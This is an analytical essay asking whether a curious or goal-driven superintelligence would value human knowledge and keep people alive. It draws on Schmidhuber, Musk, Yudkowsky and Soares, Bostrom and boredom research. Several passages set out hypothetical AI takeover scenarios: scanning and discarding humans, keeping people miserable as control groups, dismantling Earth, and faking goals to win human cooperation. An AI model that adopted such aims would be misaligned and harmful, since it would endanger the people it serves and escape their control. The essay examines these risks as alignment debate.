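In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) draws a stronger conclusion from Hayek's remark about statistics, which is that not even an all-powerful language model could deal with dispersed information. That seems to go too far, since a language model can take in a docker's message about a damaged crane word for word. A better reason to doubt that it would know about the crane is that the docker may never send the message.

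Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less independence for local managers, and they find early evidence largely consistent with this. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, explains their mechanism as headquarters getting access to local knowledge without having to leave the decision to local people. If they are right, Hayek's case for letting the person on the spot decide becomes weaker, but what that person knows is still worth learning because headquarters uses it. Headquarters might need a welder less once it had recorded her skill, though it would still need the recording.

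The same distinction applies to a more hostile argument in If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, which contends that people would only slow a superintelligence down. It says that a chess program with a human partner now plays worse than the program alone, and that doctors who work with an AI often diagnose worse than the AI does by itself. It adds that if diverse opinions were useful, a superintelligence could design minds far more diverse than ours. This is a good argument against relying on human judgment, but people can also have facts that the system lacks. A chess partner has none to contribute because the program can already see the whole board, whereas a patient can say when the pain began. Newly designed minds could offer many interpretations of Pliny's letters, but since none of them saw the eruption, they would still depend on his account of it.

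### Writing for AI readers

Some writers already act as if AI systems will go on learning from people. In *If you are reading this, AI, please be kind*, a Bloomberg column from early 2025, Cowen advised anyone who posts online to treat AI systems as part of the audience. He thinks writers can teach the systems things and influence the many people who consult them. He also sees writing for AI as the best chance of intellectual immortality, because a system that has absorbed a writer's work can show the writer's great-grandchildren how the writer thought.

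Gwern has larger hopes. Kagan-Kans (2025) reports in The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* that Gwern thinks text in the early training data could alter the course of later systems, which will increasingly teach themselves. That depends on whether early influence compounds or becomes diluted as systems improve. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher, told Kagan-Kans that if it becomes diluted, people would be left with a "rather uninspiring amount of influence".

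Gwern gives more modest practical advice in *Writing for LLMs So They Listen*. He tells people to avoid summaries and easily documented facts, and to record things that nobody else will. His ideal text is written by a farmer in an African language that hardly appears online, and describes how he built a fence, which materials he rejected and what broke. Gwern concedes that the only things worth writing for AI systems may soon be unrecorded observations and researchers' most obscure findings.

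Scott Alexander replies that such help has a time limit. In *Writing For The AIs*, he argues that if a system simply averages the opinions in its training data, his essay on atheism will barely affect the result, and somebody else can publish 5,000 novels to shift the average. If the system thinks for itself, it does not need the essay. The concept of value of information suggests a third possibility. A text would keep its influence as long as it contained evidence that bears on the system's choices and that the system couldn't get more easily elsewhere, and the quality of the prose would hardly matter.

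Alexander's reply is strongest for truths that a thinker could work out. An argument for atheism mostly draws conclusions from premises that are available elsewhere. Good's ideal agent would gain nothing from it, or from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because it already knows everything that follows from what it knows. For a real superintelligence, the benefit would be the work the text saved, which would shrink as thinking took less effort. Summaries of published evidence would likewise mostly save work, since the system could read the original studies.

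The reply fails in principle for facts that someone must observe, because a system could not work out by thought alone which of the farmer's posts snapped. *Writing for LLMs So They Listen* also mentions wild burros that ambushed tourists at a corner of a trail to steal their lunch, until someone rounded them up and had them put down a month later, so nobody can observe them now. Still, many unrepeatable observations would be almost useless, because few decisions depend on details like where the burros stood. Alexander's time limit does apply to facts that can still be checked, such as the height of a hill, once the system has instruments good enough to measure them itself.

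Facts about people are the hardest case for him, and he largely concedes it. He has no practical objection to the idea that writing could help an AI system model its author, but the prospect gives him the creeps, and he says many people share a style and a set of opinions, so the result might not really be him. A system could still use the model to persuade him, console him or give him what he wanted. A superintelligence also can't refute a preference the way it can refute an argument, though if someone writes that she would rather be told bad news at once, it might predict when she will change her mind.

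One more person's written account of themselves might add little to a system that had already read millions. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* proves a version of this for messages between language models, showing that the sender's best possible performance improves by less and less as it is allowed to use more information about the receiver. The gain from a new text about people would then depend on how much its author differed from those the system had already read. Gwern recommends writing about undocumented cultures partly because so little text about them exists, although he doubts that it would much improve a system's general reasoning.

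## The view that a curious superintelligence would find humanity interesting

A curious agent might keep reading a text after it stopped being useful. Schmidhuber has worked out in detail what such an agent would find rewarding, and Musk has argued that a curious superintelligence would want humanity to continue. Both assume that the system would be curious, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. Even a curious system might find human writing fascinating without wanting to keep the writers alive, so the claim that its interest in human knowledge would protect people needs a separate argument.

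### Compression progress

Schmidhuber has designed curious machines since 1990. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he starts from the idea that anyone who understands some data can describe them more briefly. A full record of the positions of a thousand falling apples would be very long. Someone who knows Newton's law of gravity needs to record little more than where and when each apple started to fall. Einstein's general relativity shortened the description of the physical world further by explaining observations that did not fit Newton's predictions.

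Schmidhuber's agent has two parts. A compressor stores everything the agent has observed and looks for shorter ways to describe it, while a controller decides what the agent does next. The controller earns a reward whenever the compressor improves:

$$r = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

Here *h* is the agent's whole history of observations, and *C(p, h)* is the number of bits the compressor *p* needs to describe it. The reward is the number of bits the agent has saved by learning. Both compressors have to describe the same history, because otherwise each new observation would lengthen the description and reduce the reward.

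Suppose the agent scans a library that at first takes 10 million bits to store. In the first month it learns spelling and grammar, which let it predict many letters from the ones before them. In the second month it learns which plots recur, who copied from whom and how people tend to behave. After that it finds no more patterns. It also has a 10-million-bit recording of white noise, the hiss of an untuned radio.

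| What the agent studies | Bits before | Bits after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library, first month | 10 million | 6 million | 4 million |
| The library, second month | 6 million | 4 million | 2 million |
| The library, third month | 4 million | 4 million | 0 |
| The noise, any month | 10 million | 10 million | 0 |

The agent gets no reward for studying the noise because it can't learn to predict it. Schmidhuber's first curious machines, in 1990, were rewarded for prediction errors, and he soon pointed out that such a machine might stay in front of a noisy screen forever. His later designs reward improvement in prediction instead. In the third month, the agent gets no more reward for studying the library either. The remaining 4 million bits might include the names of minor characters and the dates of letters, some of which could still be useful.

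Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an agent if the agent can describe them briefly, and interesting if their description is getting shorter. A song that someone has just heard ten times may still be beautiful but is no longer interesting, while a song in a completely unfamiliar style may seem like noise. He thinks science and art both reward people in this way, because both reveal patterns they had not noticed. His evidence about people was mostly anecdotal, such as the grin he saw in the mirror while learning to juggle, but a machine built to his formula would follow it even if people do not.

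The theory predicts that such a machine would be interested in human works, because they are full of patterns, but that its interest would fade. For a fixed library, the total reward equals the starting length minus the final length, a difference of 6 million bits here, however the agent studies it. A superintelligence might earn somewhat more by finding patterns that people had missed, just as trained listeners hear more structure in Schönberg's twelve-tone music than untrained ones. It would probably also get through the library much faster than a human scholar.

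However, the system might have much less to gain from the start. If it already knew English and a good deal about people, it might need only 4.5 million bits to store the library on first reading, which would leave half a million bits of reward. A system pretrained on human text would have similarly little to gain from most books.

The agent's interest could return after it fades. Schmidhuber notes that there is no general method for finding the shortest description of any data, so the agent usually couldn't be sure it had found every pattern. He also wants it to store its entire history, so it could return to the library if a later discovery, perhaps about how institutions fail, let it describe the old records more briefly. In one version of the theory, the agent also earns a reward for making its description faster to run, but this would hardly prolong its interest. Each doubling of speed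 is worth one bit, so making the description a million times faster would earn only about 20 bits.

Schmidhuber's curious agent would often move on before it had found every pattern in its data. He says it will get bored with data if it could learn to compress something else with less effort. In his theory, a superintelligence could therefore ignore human works full of undiscovered patterns if it could find other patterns faster elsewhere.

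### What Schmidhuber expects

In *Taking the AI's Perspective*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to Schmidhuber the view that AI would by default be fascinated by humanity and protective of it. He was much less reassuring in *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American. He predicted there that some AIs would remain fascinated with life, "at least as long as they don't fully understand it", but he expected most AIs to be more interested in the opportunities for robots and software life in space, which has far more resources than Earth.

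Schmidhuber's qualification about understanding is what the theory of compression progress would predict. Life is also a broader subject than humanity, so an AI fascinated with life might study bacteria rather than people. He did not expect people to play a significant part in spreading intelligence through the universe, but told readers that this was all right because they should see civilisation as one step towards greater complexity.

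In a 2011 email interview, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber wrote that all attempts to make sure that only friendly AIs exist "seem doomed". He expected that once somebody published a practical recipe for self-improving AI, many users would give their systems many different goals, which would often conflict at least partly with human ones, and competition would decide which systems became dominant. On this account, curiosity might make some AIs interested in people, but it would give people little protection from the rest.

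### Musk's argument

When Elon Musk presented his company xAI in July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and truth-seeking because, to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (quoted in Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He thought that people were probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined. He also said that he preferred this plan to programming morality into a system, because that would require someone to decide whose morality to use (quoted in Scott Alexander, 2023, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*).

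Musk had earlier expected computers to find people tedious. In a 2019 conversation with Alibaba founder Jack Ma, he estimated that human speech conveys a few hundred bits a second, or perhaps a few thousand, and said it would sound like whale song to a computer. Business Insider reported that he predicted the computer would get impatient and that talking to humans would be "like talking to a tree". He repeated the comparison in August 2024, a year after he launched xAI. According to Fortune (2024), he said AI would get "bored" waiting for people without brain implants to speed up human communication.

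The two claims are compatible, because something slow can still be interesting. Biologists study trees and whale song, for example. A fast machine could do other work while it waited for the next word, or listen to many people at once. If 8 billion people each talked at 250 bits a second, they would produce 2 trillion bits a second, although most of it would be repetitive. Slow speech also matters much less for knowledge that people have already written down, because a machine can read it at its own speed.

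Musk has since sounded less sure that AI will turn out well, but he has kept the argument. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reported that he thought AI would "most likely" be good for mankind, and that he wanted to be there to see it even if it was not. In a video that circulated on X in early 2026, he again called a maximally curious AI the safest kind, according to The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity*.

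In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued more fully that an AI has to be curious to understand the universe, and that a curious AI would want to know where humanity is going. He said it would learn more by watching people "grow and prosper" than by eliminating them, and called Mars "kind of boring" compared with Earth because it has a bunch of rocks. He added that these were only probabilities, and that he did not think people would control something vastly more intelligent than they are.

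Patel asked whether people were the most interesting thing that an AI could make out of the same atoms. Musk replied that they were more interesting than rocks, and Patel pointed out that the AI could turn people into something more interesting still. Musk then gave a better answer, which was that if the AI eliminated humanity, it would gain the material for only a tiny number of extra robots, all much like the ones it already had, and would lose the information associated with humanity.

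In this form the argument only requires people to be more interesting than whatever the AI could do with the resources they use, not to be the most interesting thing in the universe. Those resources are small, since the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, as Schmidhuber notes in a 2017 essay. Suppose a superintelligence collected all the Sun's light and used it to make a trillion bits of compression progress a year. If its progress was proportional to its energy, it would lose less than 1,000 bits a year by leaving the biosphere alone, and people might well be worth more than that. But sparing them early on, when Earth's resources were nearly all the system had, would mean giving up a much larger share of its progress.

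In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that an AI bored by identical robots could simply make different ones. He also objects that Musk conflates the goal of understanding the universe with the goal of seeing interesting things. If an AI wants to understand everything, the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere. Alexander gives a similar example in which an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system empties the solar system, and can then be certain it knows everything there.

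An agent that seeks beauty, in Schmidhuber's sense, wants a short description of the world, so it has a reason to make the world simpler. An agent that seeks interest wants its description to keep getting shorter, and it has no such reason because it would learn nothing from an empty solar system. Schmidhuber makes the same point about a machine that sits in the dark, where it can soon predict everything and earns no further reward. So Musk's plan would work better with a system that wanted to keep improving its description than with one that only wanted a short description.

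Patel also objected that curiosity can be selective. Soviet and Nazi physicists made real discoveries, so they must have sought the truth about physics, but that was no reason to want them to become more powerful. Musk answered that scientists stuck in a system will do their physics within it. This explains how they could work for bad governments, but not why a machine very curious about physics would be curious about people, let alone care about them.

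### Puzzles with hidden seeds

Yudkowsky raised a more precise objection with Schmidhuber after a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of AI. He argued that a machine whose only goal was to find simple explanations for complicated observations could manufacture both. It would need a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short number, called the seed, into a long series of digits that looks random. The machine could then build a device that displayed the digits and later revealed the seed.

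Suppose the seed is 100 bits long and the generator turns it into 10 million bits of output. Before the machine learns the seed, it finds no pattern in the output, so it needs all 10 million bits to describe it. Afterwards it needs only the seed and the generator, which might take 2,000 bits. This saves almost 10 million bits, more than the 6 million it could save by learning from the whole library. It could then build a million more devices, each with a different seed. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the machine could satisfy its desire thousands or millions of times more per second this way than by keeping people around and talking to them.

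The machine couldn't choose the seeds itself, because Schmidhuber's agent remembers everything it does and would already have the short description. But it could easily have each device choose a seed at random and keep it hidden for a while. Hiding the seeds wouldn't work on a machine with unlimited computing power, which could try every seed and describe the output briefly from the start. But every real machine has limited computing power, and Schmidhuber's theory is explicitly about agents with such limits.

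The objection also weakens the argument from sunlight. Suppose the system used the biosphere's share of the Sun's light to run a million of these devices, and each one saved it 10 million bits a second. Together they would save it 10 trillion bits a second, five times as much as 8 billion people could provide by talking, even if every bit they spoke were a discovery.

Yudkowsky does not report an answer from Schmidhuber, but the 2008 paper suggests one. Schmidhuber thinks agents should compress their past because the patterns they find usually help them predict the future. A seed predicts only the output of one device, whereas a reader who learns how jealousy works from one novel can use that knowledge to understand others. So a designer might reward only patterns that help the agent predict something new.

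That would rule out the simplest version of the trick, but the machine could still build a thousand devices whose seeds all followed from a single master seed. Learning how the first few seeds were related would then help it predict the rest. Alexander expects most formal definitions of curiosity to have this kind of problem, with some "superstimulus" that people would find very boring. One of his examples is an AI that values complexity and replaces people with random noise. Schmidhuber's formula avoids that failure because noise never becomes easier to describe.

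Yudkowsky's objection is strong against a machine whose only goal is compression progress. Such a machine might never read a human book, because it could always make more progress with its devices in the same time. The objection is weaker against a machine with several goals, or one whose curiosity resembled a person's. People could spend their lives generating random sudokus and looking up the answers, but hardly anyone wants to. Developers might give a machine more humanlike curiosity, by design or by training it on human text, but nobody has a formula for it.

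Yudkowsky and Soares use an example from biology to show how easily people overlook such solutions. Some biologists once expected evolution to make predators restrain themselves so that they did not run out of prey. In the late 1970s, Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favoured groups with slow population growth. Instead of evolving to eat less, some beetles became worse at laying eggs, and others became cannibals that especially liked larvae. The result is a good reason not to assume that a powerful search for some outcome will find the solution people would like best, though it doesn't show what any particular AI would want.

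### Fruit flies, hens and chimpanzees

Even if a superintelligence found people more interesting than any puzzle it could make, its curiosity might not protect them. Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually fare badly as a result. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, and keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might also keep people in tanks and poke them to see what happens.

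Alexander also expects the interest to wear off. Scientists have sometimes raised colonies of extremely contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to less pleasant experiments, such as measuring how long rats would struggle before they drowned. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals because they were inconvenient, run simulations until it understood the general principles of intelligent life, and then take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. Each step is a guess, but his point about waning interest agrees with Schmidhuber's theory.

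In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares give egg farming as an example in which the interest does not wane. Keeping hens is still the cheapest way to produce eggs, and most producers want as many eggs as they can get for their money. This has led to factory farms and hens bred to lay faster. Hens' lives improve mainly when somebody with power cares about the hens themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore doubt that free and happy people would be the most efficient source of truths, even for an AI that wanted the sort of truths people tell.

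The comparison with hens has a weakness, because captivity changes how people behave but leaves a hen's eggs much the same. Primatologists who want to know how chimpanzees live in the wild have to watch them there and interfere as little as they can. A superintelligence that wanted to know where humanity would go on its own would likewise have to leave it alone. This is probably the best reply to Alexander on Musk's behalf, and it fits an example that Musk likes. When Patel observed that people who study the universe do nothing to expand the chimpanzees' territory, Musk replied that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but had set up protected zones for them instead.

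Musk returned to the chimpanzee comparison in an October 2026 interview with his biographer, Walter Isaacson. According to a Chinese digest, Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he said that a superintelligence would treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, observing them from a distance without trying to rule them. He again recommended building curiosity into AI systems so that they would value human civilisation as a specimen of evolution. But the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, in *Elon Musk nói 50% khả năng thế giới là mô phỏng*, reported that he accepted that a superintelligence might not care about people's interests. He joked, "I hope AI is nice to us," according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’*.

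The chimpanzee reserve is a less comforting model than Musk suggests. Chimpanzees are endangered despite their protected zones, which people set up partly out of compassion and not only to study them. An observer who was merely curious would have no reason to stop a war or cure a plague, and might have a scientific reason not to. So even curiosity that required people to be free would do little for their welfare.

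Musk's plan would also be hard to carry out. Alexander notes that many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. A system that explored lost Mayan cities and the moons of Neptune would seem very curious, but it might be curious only about things that already exist. It might then forbid people to have children, because new people would complicate what it was studying. Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop.

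### Whether the system would need living people

Much of what would interest a superintelligence about people is already on record, and the records could outlast the people. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI that cared about its own history might preserve human brains, or store a digital file of how every atom in them was arranged. They do not consider it a happy ending, but the most plausible story they know in which people go on living in any sense is that the AI sells a copy of its records to distant aliens, who run digital versions of people for their own purposes.

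An agent built on Schmidhuber's principles would keep its records of people because it never discards data, but it would have no rule requiring it to preserve the people themselves. A superintelligence could therefore value everything in the world's libraries and still let humanity die out.

The best counterargument is that only living people can produce new human knowledge and correct the AI when it misunderstands them. Musk's point to Patel about lost information is similar. Archaeologists have found more than a hundred small, hollow bronze dodecahedra from the Roman Empire, and no surviving text explains what they were for. A living Roman might have been able to explain them. A superintelligence with only records of people would have many such questions, including some it did not think of until no one was left to answer them.

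Killing people is also irreversible, so an AI that might reconsider later has a reason to keep them alive. If it is unsure which questions it will want to ask in a thousand years, it has some reason to keep the people who could answer them, as long as this takes few resources. The reason would be stronger early on, when the AI understood people less well, but keeping them would also take the largest share of its resources then.

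Digital copies might answer some of these questions. Alexander assumes that a superintelligence could scan and simulate people, and a sufficiently exact simulation of a Roman could explain a dodecahedron as well as a real one could. Nobody knows how to make such a copy. If an AI simulated people from an incomplete theory of them, the simulations' answers would repeat its mistakes, so it would need some real people to check them against. Copies good enough to make this check unnecessary might be people themselves, and then it would matter how the AI treated them.

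Checking a theory of human behaviour doesn't take 8 billion people, though. A random sample of 1,000 can estimate the share of a population that holds an opinion to within about 3 percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 to within about 1. These figures are almost the same whether the population is a million or a billion. A superintelligence that wanted only to correct its model of individual people could probably do so with a small fraction of those now alive.

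A sample of people would be less useful for studying societies. Ten thousand people could not show how a country of 300 million would develop, because they would not have its cities, markets or political parties. Musk's question about where humanity will go is about societies, so an AI that asked it would have a reason to keep a large population. It would also have a reason to keep watching, since there is only one actual human history and its outcome is not yet known.

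If a superintelligence kept people only out of curiosity, that reason would last only as long as they could surprise it. People would then be in much the same position as in the simulation Musk described to Patel. He said that if we live in a simulation, whoever runs it will end it when it becomes boring, just as people end their own boring simulations. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* reports that he repeated the idea to Isaacson and concluded that the most important thing is "just don't be boring".

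New human science might not keep a superintelligent system interested, because the system could probably make most of the same discoveries sooner. New art that revealed something about the artist would interest it more. People would be most likely to surprise it with facts about themselves, such as what they came to want after living alongside it for a century.

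## The view that a superintelligence need be neither curious nor bored

Musk's advice not to be boring only matters if a superintelligence can be bored. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares think it might feel neither boredom nor curiosity. They expect it would still learn whatever helped it reach its goals, which might include a great deal from people, and ignore the rest.

### Learning without delight

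Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A system could be extremely skilled in this sense and use that skill only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

His reason is that a search for good plans can serve any goal, much as a route planner works as well for a trip to a casino as for one to a hospital. He allows exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. For the same reason, a system that hated learning would be unlikely to be superintelligent, but one that was merely indifferent to learning could still do a lot of it.

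Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, explains why a superintelligence without curiosity would still gather information: agents with very different final goals are likely to share this instrumental goal. A superintelligence that only wanted to count an island's grains of sand would want to know about tides, because tides move sand, but it would probably have no use for the islanders' lullabies. Bostrom lists scientific curiosity and a taste for refined culture among the values that nobody should assume a superintelligence would share.

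An agent without curiosity might still go on learning for a very long time. Bostrom imagines one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can recount them and then test whether its counting was reliable. Each test is worth less than the one before, but if the agent has no better use for its resources, it will keep testing. Other agents might want to discard knowledge they already have. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. Similarly, a superintelligence might delete human archives after taking everything it needed from them, if it had a better use for the storage and was confident that it would not need them again.

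The orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible. It doesn't imply that most superintelligences would lack curiosity, or that engineers couldn't build a curious one. Bostrom says that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that valued things like curiosity, and that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the person's motives. He thought a machine that cared only about the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build. He wrote this in 2012, years before developers began to train large models on human writing. Such training gives systems a very different start from a single goal written in by a programmer.

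### Another way to do the work of curiosity

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that a superintelligence could investigate the unknown without delighting in discovery. They consider the objection that an agent that never investigates will miss things it needed to know, and may even die as a result. They reply that a superintelligence would surely give itself a delight in discovery if it would otherwise find out nothing, but that it could instead estimate when information is likely to be worth having and get it then.

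The difficult case for this view is information whose worth nobody can foresee. A curious person might dig up a discoloured patch of ground and find buried treasure, but a calculating machine can't list what might be down there. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the machine could still find a reason to dig by learning from earlier cases. Suppose that one odd patch in 200 has hidden something worth 500, and that digging takes effort worth 1. The average patch is then worth 2.5, so the machine should dig even though it has no idea what is under this one. If the effort were worth 3, it should not. Such a mind might always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, investigate odd patches only when that took little effort, and revise its policy as the results came in.

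Human records would help in setting such a policy. The history of science includes many questions that people investigated for no practical reason, and it shows which kinds later led to useful results. A superintelligence with no curiosity of its own might therefore study the results of human curiosity closely.

The objection is partly right. Estimating the value of information takes computing power, and so does deciding which estimates are worth making. An agent with limited computing power must at some point rely on a rule of thumb, and a drive that rewards learning is one that takes little computation. Curiosity might also lead an agent to investigate a subject it wrongly believes is worthless. Without curiosity, the agent will never look into the subject and so may never discover its mistake.

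Yudkowsky and Soares expect a calculating agent to explore its environment at random and set aside time for subjects that seem unimportant, in case they prove useful. It would behave much like a curious agent until it was certain that a subject had no further use.

Curiosity doesn't reveal the unforeseeable either. People's instincts about what to investigate evolved because they helped their ancestors, so they also depend on past cases, and evolution adjusts them slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that students are often bored by the mathematics of lightning, which has far more practical value than stories about Thor. Limited computing power is a good reason to expect some rule that favours exploration, especially early in a system's development, when it can't yet estimate much. It is a weaker reason to expect a superintelligence to love learning.

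An agent without a drive to be curious would also have little reason to add one. People open car doors to get into cars, and it would be odd to want a drug that made opening them pleasurable. Someone who took it might keep opening and closing the door instead of getting in. Similarly, chess players protect their pawns when that helps them win, and they would play worse if they grew fond of the pawns.

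The promise of pleasure would not persuade such an agent to change its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It may correctly predict that if it changed itself to pursue happiness, it would be happy and never want to change back. But it would also predict fewer cubes, and it would decide by its present goal. An AI that did care about feeling good could make itself feel good all the time without first discovering anything.

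One exception, which Bostrom notes, is that an agent may have reason to adopt a new final goal if others can see its goals and will treat it better for having the right ones. People might cooperate more readily with a system that was sincerely interested in them, so the system might make itself so. Bostrom gives the human example of someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to value the child for its own sake later. A superintelligence would have this kind of reason only if people had something it wanted and some way of inspecting its motives. If it were far more powerful than people, it might not need their cooperation for long.

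### One galaxy of cheesecake

An agent with limited time has to divide it between trying new options and using the best one it has found. Decision theorists call this the exploration-exploitation trade-off. Suppose a baker has a cheesecake recipe worth 6 per cake. She also has an untried recipe that has a one in four chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth nothing. She can bake the new recipe once and then use whichever is better.

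| Cakes left to bake | Total if she never tries the new recipe | Average total if she tries it once |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 23.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 30.5 |
| 100 | 600 | 695.5 |

The new recipe is probably bad, but it is worth trying if she has at least five cakes left to bake. Her reason to try it has nothing to do with being tired of the old one.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to turn into it. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it has to experiment. It might spend its first million years using up a galaxy on every plausible kind of cheesecake, never eating exactly the same one twice. Once further improvements became infinitesimal, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the tastiest kind it had found and eat that until the end of time. It would know that people would find this boring, but it would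 not care.

Devoting a galaxy to experiments uses only a billionth of the agent's resources, so it is worthwhile if it improves the remaining cheesecakes by more than about one part in a billion. An agent that can't be bored therefore need not get stuck with the first decent recipe it finds, as people usually worry it would. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a real superintelligence to care about cheesecake. They expect its goals to be much more complicated.

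Human cookbooks would be useful to this agent only at first, and probably not for long, because its own experiments would soon cover every recipe in them.

But the example depends on the best recipe staying the best. Sutton's big world hypothesis describes a world that keeps changing, so an agent in it has to keep exploring. If the supply of ingredients changed, or a rival turned up, last year's recipe might no longer be the best. An agent whose goals involved living people would have to keep exploring for as long as people kept changing. So a lack of boredom leads to endless repetition only when the agent's goals have a best solution that stays the same.

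### What boredom does for people

Psychologists mostly treat boredom as a signal. *On the Function of Boredom* (Bench and Lench, 2013) argues that it moves people to pursue a new goal when the old one is no longer beneficial. A bored person pays less attention to the task, finds boredom unpleasant, and becomes physically more alert and ready to do something else. According to *The bright side of boredom*, people who could not be bored would stay trapped in unfulfilling situations. *A Primer on the Role of Boredom in Self-Controlled Sports and Exercise* compares boredom to pain, which is also unpleasant but useful.

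Several of these theories draw on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative someone gives up by doing something. *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* cites work in which boredom indicates that this cost is rising. Every agent that could be doing something else has opportunity costs, so it may seem that every intelligent agent would need boredom.

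A superintelligence would need some way to notice when to switch activities, but it would not have to find repetition unrewarding. It could keep comparing its present activity with the alternatives and switch at the right moment. Human boredom is a rather poor guide by comparison. A night watchman may be very bored even when watching is the best thing he could be doing. *A Primer on the Role of Boredom in Self-Controlled Sports and Exercise* describes recent work in which people who got bored during a pleasant experience seemed to switch to an unpleasant one. They seem to have wanted something different more than something better. All of this research is about people, and Bench and Lench note that there is relatively little of it. It can help explain why humans have boredom, but it can't settle whether a very different mind would need boredom.

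Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) treats human boredom as a value. He thinks evolution may have given people boredom to make them explore, but that they now want novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex even when they use birth control. He ranks boredom among his top three human qualities, with sympathy and consciousness, and thinks losing any one of them would remove most of the future's value. He also warns against inferring that any rational agent must sometimes get bored because it has to balance exploring new options with exploiting known ones.

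Part of Yudkowsky's evidence is that human boredom is selective. People don't get bored with breathing or with thinking in general, although both are repetitive. They do get bored with replaying one level of a video game, even if the colours change slightly each time. He suggests that people should seek novelty at a level between thinking in general and small changes of colour, in activities that can still teach them something. His example of an agent without this value is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. It would use some of its resources to look for better ways to make them, and always use the best method it had found so far. As improvements became rarer, it would think less and make more paperclips.

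The paperclip maker shows that a capable agent could do without boredom, but not how common such agents would be. Some readers of the essay doubted that Yudkowsky was describing human boredom. One pointed out that many people enjoy playing the same racing game thousands of times. Another pointed out that interest can recover, so eating strawberries every six months need not become less enjoyable each time. If people differ this much, minds with a different origin might differ from them far more.

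Yudkowsky's remarks on aliens suggest that a superintelligence could also be too easily bored to take an interest in people. Aliens with a stricter sense of boredom than ours might look at one day in one person's life and never bother with anyone else. Only civilisations with similar kinds of boredom would find each other worth visiting. A superintelligence that never got bored might read more of what people have written, because it would study its ten-millionth parish register as carefully as the first if it expected to learn something useful.

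### The tedium of an endless life

The philosopher Bernard Williams claimed in 1973 that anyone who lived for ever would eventually become bored. His example was Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek. She has taken an elixir of life and been 42 for three hundred years. Everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character has already happened to her. She finds life joyless, refuses another dose and dies.

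Williams distinguished conditional desires, which people have only assuming they will go on living, from categorical desires, which give them a reason to go on. The desire for painkillers is conditional, since even someone who wants to die may have it, whereas the desire to finish a novel gives a person a reason to be alive next year. Williams thought that anyone with a fixed character would eventually run out of categorical desires. A change of character might bring new ones, but 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) explains that he did not find this outcome desirable either, because the person has no interest now in those future desires.

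Williams was writing about creatures like us, and his argument would not apply to every machine. *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) uses the term "content-boredom" for the state of having run out of categorical desires. The cheesecake eater would never reach it, because there would always be another cheesecake to want. Nor would a system that calculates pi, because the decimals never end. Both would always have more to do, though their lives would be extremely monotonous by human standards.

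Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin argue that even people need not become bored. People tire of some pleasures but can keep enjoying others, such as good food, music and sex, at least if they space them out. Many projects also have no obvious end. For example, by the time doctors had cured every present disease, new ones would have appeared. 1000-Word Philosophy gives the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works, a project that is hard to imagine ever finishing.

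The philosopher A. G. Gorman argues that some people with special psychological features might enjoy an immortal life, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. The designers of an AI might not have to make this bet if they could choose its psychology, but at present they can't do so reliably.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suspect that Williams's supporters picture life as a library with a fixed number of books, which an immortal reader would eventually finish. They reply that people keep writing new novels, so the reader would never catch up. This is a good reply for a human reader. If people write a thousand good novels a year and someone reads fifty, the list of unread ones keeps growing. But a superintelligence that could read all thousand in an hour would quickly run out, so human writing probably would not keep it busy, although the rest of the universe might.

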